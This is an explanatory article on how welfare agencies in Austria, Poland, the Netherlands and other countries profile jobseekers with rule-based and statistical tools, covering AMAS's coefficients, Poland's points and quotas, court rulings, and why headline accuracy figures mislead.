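# Jobseeker profiling by welfare agencies: accuracy, caseworkers, courts, and lessons for overseeing AI

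## What are jobseeker profiling tools, and how do they work?

Jobseeker profiling means sorting unemployed people by how likely they are to find work, so that a public employment service can decide who gets help, how soon and how much. These services are state bodies that register and advise unemployed people and control access to job programmes such as training, wage subsidies and intensive counselling. In some countries, caseworkers, the employees who meet jobseekers, sort them using their own judgement. In others, the caseworker receives a result from a profiling tool, which scores the jobseeker or assigns them to a group using a list of fixed rules or a statistical model.

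The United States had a fully operational statistical system in 1996 and Australia had one in 1998, according to Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven (2019), in *Statistical profiling in public employment services*, a comparison for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Many others have followed, especially in Europe. The OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers* puts the share of member countries' services with a profiling tool at 78%, from a survey in spring 2023. Roughly one service in six had a profiling tool that used AI, mostly machine learning of a fairly conventional kind. (Some published figures run much higher. The 63% in The Brussels Times' *Rise in digital tools reshapes jobseeker services as EU labour markets evolve* (2026) covers AI for profiling or for matching people to vacancies, which is a wider category.)

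### Why agencies ration help, and why they want to know early

Austria's employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS), has typical duties: by law it must bring workers and employers together, help people overcome obstacles to getting a job, ensure that groups at particular risk of unemployment get suitable support, and be economical. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court describes these duties in a judgment on the agency's profiling tool (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023).

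Employment services rarely have the staff or money to offer every jobseeker a personal adviser and a training place. In Greece, the average counsellor had 665 clients in May 2024, according to the OECD. Across Europe, 62% of services reported staff cuts between 2023 and 2025, according to The Brussels Times, and spending has fallen in real terms over the longer run. Offering everyone this much help would also be wasteful, because many people find work quickly on their own. Researchers call the cost of helping them "deadweight", and Desiere and colleagues describe profiling as a way to reduce it and move the resources to people who need them more.

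An agency that waits twelve months knows who has become long-term unemployed, but by then it has missed the chance to prevent it. If it gives everyone intensive help from the first day, it pays to help many people who would have left unemployment anyway. Profiling is meant to avoid both problems by predicting, at registration or soon after, who will still be out of work much later. The Australian, Italian and Dutch models look twelve months ahead, while the Flemish and Swedish models look six months ahead.

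### Judgement, rules and statistics

Germany relies on caseworkers to profile jobseekers. They interview each person for about an hour at the start of unemployment, then classify the person as easy or hard to integrate into the labour market. The second group gets more intensive support. Caseworkers can consider information that isn't in any database, but spending an hour on each person is expensive.

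Rule-based profiling replaces the interview with conditions written in advance. Until October 2018, the employment service in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, aimed to reach jobseekers under 25 within four months and everyone else within twelve. Such a rule is easy to explain and change, but it isn't really a forecast. Desiere and colleagues point out that a young jobseeker in Flanders had better prospects than a 55-year-old with the same education. The young jobseeker was still more likely to see a caseworker, because the rule reflected a political priority for the young. Rules can also be complicated. Poland used a points system based on personal characteristics and an online questionnaire, and such a system can be hard for caseworkers and jobseekers to follow.

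In statistical profiling, analysts use the records of thousands of former jobseekers, whose outcomes they know, to estimate how each characteristic was associated with finding work. They then use these estimates to weight the characteristics of new jobseekers.

This method estimates a jobseeker's chances from the average for people with the same recorded characteristics. It still treats jobseekers as members of a group, but the groups are smaller than those a simple rule creates, because a model can weigh many characteristics at once. Desiere and colleagues credit the method with treating jobseekers as individuals, but they qualify this later in the same paper by explaining that its estimates are based on group averages.

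Most countries mix the methods. The Dutch service uses a statistical score to decide whom to invite to a first interview, but a fixed rule guarantees an interview after six months regardless of score. In Austria, fixed rules overrode the model for young people, and an adviser (the Austrian term for a caseworker) could override it for anyone.

### From data to service

A statistical tool works as a chain, and people make choices at every link.

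Developers first choose which data to use. Some services use only what they already hold, such as age, education, earlier jobs and earlier unemployment. Others ask the jobseeker. The developers of the Dutch Work Profiler started with 550 items that might predict a return to work and cut them to 20. Nearly all of these come from an online questionnaire on topics such as work experience, physical ability to work and motivation. Flanders used more than 400 characteristics per person. Its prototype also used "click data", a record of what jobseekers did on the agency's website, but the OECD reports that the developers dropped this data from the final version because it was too incomplete.

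The next step is to choose the target variable, the measurable outcome that the model predicts. This is usually long-term unemployment, but people also leave unemployment by giving up their job search, so Ireland and Austria chose to predict employment instead. The model then turns the data into a score, normally a probability.

An agency has to choose cut-offs to sort jobseekers into groups by their probability of finding work. The Flemish service puts those with less than a 35% chance of finding work within six months in a red group, those from 35% to just under 50% in orange, those from 50% to just under 65% in yellow, and the rest in green. People with too little data for a score go into a black group. Red and black get the highest priority, and counsellors attend to the others as capacity allows. People at 34.9% and 35.1% have practically the same prospects but fall into different groups.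 Finally, the agency decides what service each group receives, a policy it can change without changing the model.

### A worked example: AMAS

The best documented of these chains is Austrian. AMS began developing the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS, roughly "labour market chances assistance system") in 2016. *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), written for the research firm that built the system, describes the method.

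AMAS used ten categories of data: age group, gender, citizenship group, education, health impairment, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market, and how long the current case had been open. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof noted that it left out motivation, debt, addiction and housing. Advisers were supposed to consider such factors in their conversations with jobseekers.

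From these data AMAS predicted two outcomes. The short-term outcome was at least 90 days of employment within seven months. The long-term outcome was at least 180 days within 24 months. Only unsubsidised jobs with full social insurance counted, though they could be part-time. Three groups followed:

- **High chances:** a probability above 66% of reaching the short-term outcome.
- **Low chances:** a probability below 25% of reaching the long-term outcome.
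- **Middle chances:** everyone else.

The two thresholds therefore sit on two different scales, and the middle group is simply what remains. No prediction defines it.

Holl and colleagues printed one equation in full as an example. It predicts the short-term outcome at the start of a case, for people with a complete four-year record. It is a logistic regression, which works in two steps. First, start from a constant of 0.10 and add a number (a coefficient) for each characteristic in which a person differs from a reference case. Call the sum *z*. Second, convert the sum into a probability with the formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which always gives a value between 0 and 1. Apart from a term for gender, the coefficients are these:

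| Characteristic | Reference case (adds 0) | Other values |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 30 | 30–49: −0.13; 50 or over: −0.70 |
| Citizenship | Austria | Other EU: +0.16; outside the EU: −0.05 |
| Education | Compulsory school at most | Apprenticeship or vocational middle school: +0.28; higher secondary school or university: +0.01 |
| Health impairment | No | Yes: −0.67 |
| Care duties | No | Yes: −0.15 |
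| Occupation | Services | Production: +0.17 |
| Regional labour market | Type 1 | Type 2: −0.34; type 3: −0.18; type 4: −0.83; type 5: −0.82 |
| Time in work, previous four years | At least 75% | Less: −0.74 |
| Number of those years with a spell of registered unemployment | None | One: +0.65; two: +1.19; three or four: +1.98 |
| Longest such spell | Under 180 days | 180 days or more: −0.80 |
| Most intensive earlier job programme | None | Support: −0.57; training: −0.21; subsidised job: −0.43 |

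Two hypothetical young Austrian men match the reference case in everything except education. The one who left after compulsory school has *z* = 0.10, or a probability of 52%. The other finished an apprenticeship, so *z* = 0.10 + 0.28 = 0.38, and his probability is 59%. With a university degree instead, his probability would be 53%. All three probabilities are below 66%, so the difference in education changes the score but not the group.

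Work history can have a larger effect. Suppose two men again match the reference case, except that each has registered as unemployed once in the previous four years. One was out of work for 100 days. His *z* is 0.10 + 0.65 = 0.75, which gives a probability of 68% and puts him in the high group. The other was out of work for 200 days, which lowers his *z* by 0.80, to −0.05, and gives a probability of 49%. If he had also spent less than three quarters of the four years in work, his probability would drop to 31%.

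Short spells of past unemployment raise the score. A man with no earlier unemployment gets 52%, but the same man would get 68% with one short spell and 89% with short spells in three of the four years. A likely explanation is seasonal work, since people who lose a job every autumn and regain it every spring have many short spells on record and an excellent chance of working again soon. The coefficients describe correlations in the Austrian data of 2015 and 2016, so they don't show that losing a job helps anyone, or that the training behind the −0.21 did harm. Place also matters a good deal, and living in a type 4 district lowers the score more than being over fifty.

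The printed equation cannot place anyone in the low group, because that requires the long-term model. The man at 31% might belong to the middle group or the low one. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, a study by researchers in Vienna and Michigan, counts 96 models in the full system, one for each combination of two outcomes, four populations (separate models covered young people, migrants and people with patchy records) and twelve points in the life of a case. The tenth data category, the length of the current case, determined which model applied. When the digital rights group epicenter.works asked for the remaining coefficients, AMS (2019) answered that documenting them would cost about €4,500, and did not supply them.

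The same letter lists three fixed rules on top of the model. Everyone under 18 went into the middle group, nobody under 25 could go into the low group, and anyone with the firm promise of a job went into the high group. The letter also explains that the agency set the thresholds far enough apart for doubtful cases to land in the middle group, because predictions were most reliable near the two ends of the scale and got steadily worse towards 50%. Holl and colleagues had described a more standard procedure, which was to pick the threshold that best balances correctly predicted successes against correctly predicted failures. The Vienna and Michigan researchers noticed the mismatch. Under both accounts the agency chose where to put the thresholds, but the letter's account fits the numbers better, since the thresholds of 66% and 25% are far apart.

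### The national tools

Desiere and colleagues compared eleven statistical models in 2019. Newer evidence on some of them comes from the OECD and from *Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 32 European public employment services.

| Country and tool | Method | Years of use | What depends on the result | Running in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services | Statistical; models differ by state | From 1996 | Referral to compulsory re-employment services | Unconfirmed; in use in 2019 |
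| Australia: Job Seeker Classification Instrument | Statistical; 18 to 49 questions | From 1998 | Service stream, and payments to private providers | Unconfirmed; in use in 2019 |
| Netherlands: Work Profiler | Statistical; 20 items | Some regions from 2011, whole country from 2015 | Early interview, or online services first | Probably; OECD reports a recent revision |
| Denmark: profilafklaringsværktøjet | Statistical; decision tree | By 2015 | Nothing automatic; advice to caseworkers | Unconfirmed; in use in 2019 |
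| Sweden: assessment support tool | Statistical; logistic regression | By 2014 | Advice on early help; optional for caseworkers | Unconfirmed; Jalvingh and colleagues list a tool for "predictive job outcomes" |
| Flanders: Next Steps | Statistical; random forest (many decision trees combined) | From October 2018 | Order in which counsellors contact people | Probably; the service reported AI "employment prediction" in 2025 |
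| Ireland: Probability of Exit | Statistical; probit regression | By 2019 | Timing of personal meetings | Unconfirmed; in use in 2019 |
| Poland | Rule-based; points | 2014 to 2019 | Client group, which guided the help on offer | No |
| Austria: AMAS | Statistical; logistic regression | Trial from November 2018; ban in 2020 | Client group, which guided the help on offer | No |
| Estonia: OTT | Statistical; gradient boosting (decision trees built in sequence), about 60 variables | By 2021 | Advice to counsellors | Probably; OECD describes it as in use |
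| Greece | Rule-based; about 30 questions | From November 2018 | One of five groups; the most job-ready get an automated plan | Probably; a revision is under way |

In the survey by Jalvingh and colleagues, Portugal counted profiling among its AI tools, Finland was developing a tool to assess how much support jobseekers need, and the Austrian service, AMS, gave a careers chatbot as its example of AI. AMS had planned to make AMAS compulsory nationwide in January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it first, and it never reached that stage. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that a court eventually annulled the ban, but by then AMS had deleted the data, and its head ruled out a revival.

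### What a score can cost someone

In the Netherlands, a jobseeker who scores more than 50 points out of 100 starts with online services and waits up to six months for a personal interview, though a caseworker can offer extra help sooner. Similarly, in Ireland, people aged 25 and over with good predicted chances of finding work agree a personal plan only after six months. A wrong score in these systems can delay someone's support but does not exclude them from it.

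The American tool is used more directly to ration services. States ranked benefit claimants by how likely they were to use up their entitlement, then filled the places in re-employment services from the top of the list. These services are compulsory, so a high rank brought an obligation as well as help. From 2016, states could also pick people from further down the ranking. In Australia, the score affects the jobseeker's service stream and how much a private provider earns for finding that person a job, so it also affects the provider's incentives.

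Austria's plan had higher stakes for jobseekers with the lowest scores. The agency, AMS, wanted to concentrate its spending on the middle group, and *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* objects that a single percentage point might then decide whether someone got full support. That objection is fair for any hard threshold but a little overstated here, because the adviser could put a person in a different group. In December 2019, AMS issued *Arbeitsmarktchancen*, a guide for staff on answering jobseekers' questions. It said that the score would not affect benefit payments and that job offers would continue. For people with low chances, it described an outside counselling centre where the first information day was compulsory and everything after it was voluntary. Those who accepted the centre's help would see their own adviser less often, while those who declined could count on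 one appointment every four months.

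## What goals were the tools built to serve?

Before anyone can fit a statistical model, someone has to choose the outcome it will predict. Employment records can show who found a job within six months, who kept one for a year and who stopped claiming benefits, but not which of these an agency should care about. *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers* (van Landeghem, Desiere and Struyven, 2021) therefore recommends that policymakers define the outcome, and decide how they will use the prediction, before they ask analysts to build a model.

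An agency can use profiling to find the people at highest risk of staying unemployed, to find those who would benefit most from help, or to divide the unemployed into groups of a size it can afford to serve. It may select quite different people depending on the goal. People confuse these goals in practice because each produces a ranked list or a set of groups, and officials can defend any of them as efficient.

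### Ranking by risk and ranking by benefit

The American system ranks people by predicted risk and fills places from the top of the list. In Kentucky, as van Landeghem and colleagues describe it, each claimant got a score from 1 to 20, and the state invited those who scored 20 first, then those who scored 19, and so on until the money ran out.

If the aim is to prevent as much long-term unemployment as possible, this works only when the people at highest risk are also the people whom the programme helps most. They may not be. Suppose an agency has one training place and two jobseekers (the figures are invented for illustration):

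| | Risk of long-term unemployment without training | Risk with training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobseeker A | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Jobseeker B | 50% | 35% | 15 points |

An agency that ranks jobseekers by risk would choose A for training, while one that ranks them by how much training would help would choose B. Training a hundred people like A would prevent about two cases of long-term unemployment, and training a hundred like B would prevent about fifteen.

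A person's risk is *p*₀ without the programme and *p*₁ with it. Ranking by risk uses *p*₀, while ranking by benefit uses *p*₀ − *p*₁. The usual profiling tool estimates only something close to *p*₀. The estimate isn't exactly *p*₀ because some of the former jobseekers in the records got help, so it reflects outcomes under whatever treatment was normal at the time. We can't tell from A's 80% risk whether training would lower it to 78% or to 40%.

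Van Landeghem and colleagues make the same point about education. A model may show that people with little schooling stay unemployed longer, but it can't predict what would happen if the agency gave them training vouchers. They suggest that agencies could instead profile people by how much a programme is likely to help them.

Benefit isn't necessarily the better goal, though. A is much worse off than B, and someone who thinks the worst-off have the first claim on public help could train A knowing that this prevents fewer cases. An agency that always seeks the largest reduction might offer people like A nothing, year after year. Benefit also depends on the programme as much as the person. A may gain little from a computer course but a great deal from debt advice or medical rehabilitation, in which case the small reduction is a reason to buy a different programme rather than give up on A.

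Where attendance is compulsory, as in Kentucky, a ranking error can also burden someone who would have found work alone.

### The case for a simple target

Even so, there are good reasons why the statistical tools in use mostly predict a simple outcome, such as whether someone finds work within six months.

An agency can measure such an outcome by waiting six months and checking its records. It can never measure benefit this way, because A either gets the training or doesn't, and nobody observes both. To estimate the difference, researchers have to compare similar people with and without the programme, ideally after allocating places at random. They have to do this separately for each programme, and again when the programme or the labour market changes. Van Landeghem and colleagues recommend combining large randomised trials with machine learning, which would be demanding for an agency that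 is short of staff.

Outsiders can also audit a simple target. If a tool gives a thousand people a 35% chance of finding work, an auditor with access to the records can check whether about 350 of them did. The Polish analysis *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?"; Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) describes this as the main strength of predictive profiling, because developers who can observe the outcome can test which variables and methods predict it best.

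Ranking jobseekers by how much they would benefit from a course may be a defensible policy, but it is also hard to explain to them. A caseworker can explain that about a third of people with a similar record found work within six months. Under a ranking by benefit, the caseworker might have to tell A that A's prospects are worse than B's but that the course would help B more.

A simple target also makes political choices easier to see. Van Landeghem and colleagues imagine a government that lowers the risk cut-off for receiving support because it worries about leaving people without help. Its successor raises the cut-off to save money. Both governments can use the same model, and if they publish the cut-off, everyone can see that only the policy has changed.

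A simple target leaves things out. Under the short-term target in Austria's AMAS, a three-month job counted as much as a permanent one. The employment service, AMS, chose the time spans for both targets itself. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* reports that Austria's Ombudsman Board criticised AMS for not making clear how and why it chose them. Still, critics could see the definition and argue about it.

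### Austria: spending on the middle group

AMS combined a model that predicted jobseekers' chances of finding work with a theory about who would benefit from help. It argued from experience that costly programmes did little to improve the prospects of people with high or low chances, because the first group would mostly find work anyway and the second would mostly not find it even after a course. AMS therefore planned to concentrate spending on the middle group, B, where it expected each euro to achieve the most.

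The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, but only half of it came from the model. The model could estimate B's 50%, but not the fall to 35%. AMS supplied that part itself and applied it to whole groups. Unless an adviser noticed the difference, the scheme treated someone with low chances who would have benefited greatly from a particular course the same as someone who would have gained nothing from it.

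Money was a motive from the start. In 2017 the Austrian Court of Auditors described the planned tool as a project to raise efficiency, at a time when AMS had more jobseekers, a flat budget and limited staff. By February 2019 the labour ministry was counting on the tool to save personnel and resources. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* treats this as a change of purpose, from stretching a fixed budget over more people to making further cuts possible. The reasons given for offering alternative support to people with low chances were also mixed. The head of AMS argued that it would suit them better than conventional training, and the Court of Auditors' report also presented it as cheaper. Both could be true, but an agency under pressure to save money has a reason to believe that the cheaper option is also the more suitable one.

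The same study objects that the system attributes unemployment largely to the characteristics of the unemployed. Apart from the state of the regional labour market, nearly everything in the score described the jobseeker. AMS was legally allowed to collect data on employers, including how they recruit, but didn't use such data in the model.

The study's most serious objection is that the model can create a feedback loop. People with low scores get less help, so they do worse, and their results appear to confirm the prediction. When the agency refits the model to newer records, similar jobseekers score even lower. Overrides by advisers and different funding rules might weaken this effect, according to the study.

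How much the loop matters depends on whether expensive programmes help people with low chances of finding work, and AMS's efficiency case rested on the view that they don't. If AMS was right, withdrawing the programmes changes no outcomes and the loop has little effect. If the programmes do help these people, the loop is real and the efficiency case is much weaker than AMS thought. Comparing similar low-chance jobseekers with and without the programmes would provide evidence on both points, whereas a more accurate forecast of who finds work would not settle the dispute.

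### Poland: the proportions came first

When the Polish labour ministry began work on its tool in 2012, the country had more than two million registered unemployed people. Places on job programmes were scarce, and fewer than 13% of registered jobseekers had received one in 2011. The existing rules gave priority to groups at particular risk, such as older people and the long-term unemployed, but these groups made up about 90% of the registered unemployed. Priority therefore meant little, and local offices largely chose for themselves whom to help. The offices had belonged to local government since 2000, so the ministry couldn't order them to choose differently, but it could draft legislation and supply their software.

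Legislation passed by parliament in March 2014 created three groups, called profiles of assistance. People in the first profile could mainly use job placement, with other help in justified cases. People in the second could get the widest range of training, subsidies and other help. People in the third did not have to look for work, but they had no right to the regular programmes. They depended on outsourced services and optional local schemes, which few offices ran.

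Trybunał Konstytucyjny's *Wyrok z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt K 53/16* (2018), the judgment in which Poland's Constitutional Tribunal later struck down part of the scheme, reproduces the relevant provisions. The statute defined a profile as the range of help appropriate to the unemployed person's needs. It required the minister to set the profiling method by regulation, with a view to increasing that person's chances on the labour market. The regulation, from May 2014, listed factors under two headings. "Distance from the labour market" covered factors such as age, education, disability and time out of work. "Readiness" to enter or return to work covered factors such as job search, availability and reasons for registering. The regulation did not set weights for these factors or boundaries between the profiles.

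The ministry kept the scoring rules in the software, and researchers know them from leaked documents and from files it released after losing a court case. The questionnaire had 24 questions. The software took eight answers from the existing register, and a caseworker picked the other sixteen from fixed lists while interviewing the jobseeker. Each answer scored 0 to 8 points, with more points for worse prospects. The software added up the points separately for distance and readiness, multiplied the two sums by coefficients, compared the results with fixed cut-offs and proposed a profile.

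Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, describe a simpler final step: one total out of a possible 155, with the second profile starting above 22 points and the third above 59. Published accounts thus differ on how the software combined the points, but the points themselves are on record. These are some of them:

| Question | Answers and points |
|---|---|
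| Education | Higher: 0; lower secondary or less: 8 |
| Age | 25–39: 0; under 25: 1; 50 or over: 5 |
| Gender | Man: 0; woman: 1 |
| Time out of work | Under 6 months: 0; 12–24 months: 2; longer: 6 |
| Place of residence | City: 0; village far from jobs: 5 |
| Foreign languages | None: 7 |
| Main reason for registering | Job offers or training: 0; unemployment benefit: 2; health insurance: 4; pre-retirement benefit: 8 |
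| Would you register if you already had health insurance? | Yes: 0; no: 4 |
| Do you expect to find work on your own? | Good chance, or a chance with support: 0; no chance, the office should find it: 7 |
| A minimum-wage job or no job? | Take the job: 0; take it on conditions: 1; stay out of work: 7 |
| When can you start? | Immediately: 0; unable to say: 8 |

An invented case shows how answers about attitude can change a jobseeker's profile. A woman over fifty left school early, speaks no foreign language, lives in a remote village and has been out of work for more than two years. Those facts give her 1 + 5 + 8 + 7 + 5 + 6 = 32 points. If all her other answers score zero, the single-total account puts her in the second profile. Now suppose that she registered for health insurance, wouldn't have registered otherwise, thinks the office should find her a job, would refuse one at the minimum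 wage, and can't say when she could start. Those answers add 4 + 4 + 7 + 7 + 8 = 30 points. Her total of 62 puts her in the third profile, where the regular programmes are closed to her.

Some of the attitudes went beyond what the law required. One question was what the jobseeker could do to improve their chances of finding work. The possible answers included moving house, working abroad, commuting for more than an hour and a half, and taking work without a contract. In its handbook, the ministry told caseworkers to treat every answer except "not prepared to do anything" as a sign of a desirable attitude. Polish labour law requires a written employment contract, so caseworkers were told to count a willingness to work illegally in the jobseeker's favour. The law also did not oblige anyone to move or to accept such a long commute.

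Ministry staff and employees of eight local offices agreed on the first version of the points through discussion, without statistical analysis. A statistician joined later, with a narrow brief. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues, the developers then changed points to raise Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that measures how strongly the answers to a set of questions correlate. Psychologists use it to check whether the items in a test measure the same hidden trait, and usually look for a value above 0.7. The developers raised alpha for the readiness scale from 0.395 in the pilot to above 0.7, but by December 2014 they hadn't reached 0.6 for the distance scale.

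A high alpha could at most have indicated that the answers were consistent with one another, not that they predicted who finds work. The method is also poorly suited to facts such as age. A psychological test assumes that the hidden trait causes the answers, as mathematical ability causes correct solutions. By that logic, a person's "distance from the labour market" would cause their age and place of residence. Adjusting points in this way detached them from actual job prospects. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues single out the 7 points for speaking no foreign language, against only 2 for one to two years of unemployment. The ministry never tested whether the scales measured what it thought they did, but was reassured that office staff had not objected en masse.

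The cut-offs served another purpose, which was to produce a split the ministry had chosen before any analysis. It wanted about 20% of the unemployed in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, and justified this on practical, economic and strategic grounds in an internal report of 2013. The statistician tried variants of the formula on pilot data until one came close to this split.

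The team had a first version with points in January 2013, six months before the ministry published its draft bill. It tested the questionnaire in 24 local offices that summer and calibrated the formula to 20–60–20 in December, before the draft regulation appeared. The ministry's management and its labour market department made the main decisions. In 2015, when the law was already in force, the ministry recalibrated the formula to 15–70–15 without telling parliament or the public. It estimated that the change would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people.

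The ministry had far too little money for the number of people entitled to priority, and some people registered as unemployed mainly to get free health insurance. The ministry had tried to separate the insurance from unemployed status, but the finance ministry wouldn't agree. Members of the team thought the third profile would collect people with no interest in a job. That profile suited people who wanted only the insurance, because it covered them without requiring them to look for work. The minister defended profiling before the Tribunal as a way to make help, and public spending on it, more effective.

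Every agency with a fixed budget has a quota, so having one isn't wrong in itself. Kentucky ranked jobseekers by a forecast and used its quota to decide how far down the list help would reach. In Poland, the score used with the quota was neither a forecast of unemployment nor an estimate of how much a person would benefit from help. Parliament had asked for help suited to each person's needs, but nobody checked whether the people in each profile had similar needs, or whether 20% or 15% of the unemployed could not be helped by ordinary programmes.

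*Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article by the legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas for the Berlin research institute HIIG, calls for courts, regulators or a special parliamentary commission to supervise the conversion of law into code. The Polish timetable suggests that this supervision would have to start early. Anyone who compared the finished software with the statute would have found points and cut-offs but not the reason for the cut-offs, which was in the ministry's calibration reports.

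The formula didn't produce the planned 15–70–15 split either. Niklas reports that 2% of the unemployed were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues give similar year-end figures for 2015 to 2019, with about 2% in the first, 63–68% in the second and 29–35% in the third. They explain that the planned split would have held only if the data caseworkers entered later had resembled the data used for calibration, but they don't say what had changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska put the number of people in the third profile, who had little or no access to job programmes, at 300,000 to 400,000 a year.

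## How accurate are the predictions?

The Polish ministry never tested whether its points predicted who would find work. Developers of statistical tools routinely test this by setting aside some past cases, running the model on them and comparing its predictions with what happened. Agencies that publish the result usually give a single percentage, which can look good even when the tool misses most of the people at risk.

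### Why one percentage misleads

Suppose 1,000 people register as unemployed and 150 of them become long-term unemployed. The agency has 150 places for early help, so its tool flags the 150 people with the highest scores, and half of those flags turn out to be right. (The figures are invented, and kinder than most real results.)

| | Became long-term unemployed | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
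| Flagged | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 775 | 850 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 people whom the tool classified correctly. Here that is 75 + 775 = 850, or 85%. An agency that flagged nobody would also score 85%, because it would be wrong about the 150 and right about the other 850.

Two other measures, precision and sensitivity, show the difference. Precision is the share of flagged people who become long-term unemployed, here 75 out of 150, or 50%. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of the long-term unemployed whom the tool had flagged, again 75 out of 150. Flagging nobody has a sensitivity of zero. Flagging 150 people at random would catch about 22 of those who become long-term unemployed, so the tool catches more than three times as many. Precision and sensitivity are equal here only because the tool flags exactly as many people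 as become long-term unemployed. If the agency flags more people, sensitivity rises and precision normally falls.

How impressive an accuracy figure is depends on the base rate, the share of all jobseekers who have the predicted outcome. If half of them do, flagging nobody is right only half the time, so 85% accuracy would be impressive. If only 15% do, flagging nobody is right 85% of the time, so a model with 85% accuracy may be no better than that.

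Researchers often report a fourth measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags, at every possible cut-off. The AUC is the probability that the tool gave a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who became long-term unemployed than to a randomly chosen person who didn't. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC is useful for comparing models because it doesn't depend on where an agency puts its cut-off, but for the same reason an agency can't use it to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

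### The figures agencies publish

Desiere and colleagues collected these figures in their 2019 comparison:

| Country | Outcome the tool predicts | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 90 days of work within 7 months; 180 days within 24 months | 80–85% |
| Ireland | Leaving unemployment for a job within 12 months | 70–86% |
| Netherlands | Unemployment of 12 months | 70% |
| Flanders | Unemployment of more than 6 months | 67%; AUC about 0.76 |
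| Denmark | Unemployment of more than 26 weeks | Above 60% |
| New Zealand | Lifetime cost of income support | AUC 0.63–0.83 |

They had no figure for Australia, Italy, Sweden, Latvia or the United States, and they give no base rate for any country, so the tools can't be ranked. For example, if 40% of Danish jobseekers were still unemployed after 26 weeks, a tool that flagged nobody would be 60% accurate. Austria's accuracy range starts higher than any other country's, but it covers two outcomes, and neither is long-term unemployment.

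Gallagher and Griffin (2023), in *(in) Accuracy in Algorithmic Profiling of the Unemployed*, searched for the methods behind such figures. They found no breakdown into false alarms and missed cases, and no account of the sample or test period. They suspect that most of the percentages measure sensitivity, which ignores false alarms. They infer this from the few tools with public test results, and they allow that some figures may combine both kinds of error. A policy brief from the same EU-funded project, *Algorithm Profiling in Public Employment Services (PES)* (2023), makes nearly the opposite complaint, that much of the reporting doesn't show how many high-risk people the models miss. Both documents ask for a statement of method beside every figure, and their disagreement supports that request.

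Gallagher and Griffin's main example is a classification tool that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tested and decided not to adopt. The original report is Matty's *Predicting likelihood of long-term unemployment* (2013). The department scored 1,085 unemployed people and followed them for twelve months. By the end of that period, 91 (8.4%) had become long-term unemployed.

| Share flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed | Precision | Sensitivity |
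|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 8% | 29 | 58 | 62 | 33% | 32% |
| Top 30% | 64 | 262 | 27 | 20% | 70% |

An official could call the second row "70% accurate", although four out of five people on the list didn't need the help. Gallagher and Griffin go too far in concluding that the tool was "operationally useless". It found 29 of the 91, whereas a random 8% of these jobseekers would have included about seven. Whether two false alarms for each correct flag is too many depends on what follows a flag, since a needless phone call does much less harm than a needless compulsory course.

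Gallagher and Griffin's Danish evidence that false alarms are high everywhere is also weaker than they suggest. The older Danish tool they cite mainly failed by overlooking people. It produced 270,953 correct flags, 171,291 false alarms and 346,270 missed cases. They count about two errors for every correct prediction, but two thirds of those errors are missed cases. Of the people the tool flagged, 61% did become long-term unemployed.

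The Irish figure has a different problem, which is that the data behind the model come mostly from before the financial crisis. The original model, described in *The Transition from Short- to Long-Term Unemployment* (2012), was built from a questionnaire given to everyone who made a claim between September and December 2006, and from tracking those people for eighteen months. According to the policy brief, the developers concluded in a 2014 review that the score was unlikely to predict the probability of long-term unemployment and instead measured relative disadvantage. One would expect this when an agency keeps using a model from a boom during a slump. The model may still rank people sensibly, but its percentages are wrong. McGuinness, Redmond and colleagues have since updated it in *Predicting the Probability of Long-Term Unemployment and Recalibrating Ireland's Statistical Profiling Model*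 (2022), so the 70–86% describes an earlier version.

### Same records, different lists

Researchers in Germany have published details that agencies leave out. Germany's employment service relies mainly on caseworkers, so the researchers simulated a tool that it could build. Bach, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*, used a 2% sample of the country's labour market records, with 643,690 unemployment spells that began between 2010 and 2016. About 15% lasted more than a year. The researchers trained four kinds of model on spells up to 2015, using 157 variables about each person's age, education, last job and work history, and tested them on 89,710 spells from 2016.

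The best was gradient boosting, the tree-based method that Estonia uses. Per 1,000 spells, its results work out as follows:

| Share flagged | Correct flags | False alarms | Missed | Accuracy | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 128 | 87.2% | – | 0% |
| Top 10% | 37 | 63 | 91 | 84.6% | 37.2% | 29.0% |
| Top 25% | 74 | 176 | 54 | 77.0% | 29.6% | 57.7% |

In this table, accuracy is highest when the tool flags nobody for help, and it falls as the tool finds more of the people at risk. An agency that chose its cut-off to maximise accuracy would therefore flag very few people.

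The choice of model made less difference than the choice of cut-off. Ordinary logistic regression, the most common method in practice, had an AUC of 0.700. A small change, adding a penalty that shrinks unhelpful coefficients, raised it to 0.760. A random forest reached 0.763 and gradient boosting 0.770, so most of the gain came from adding the penalty.

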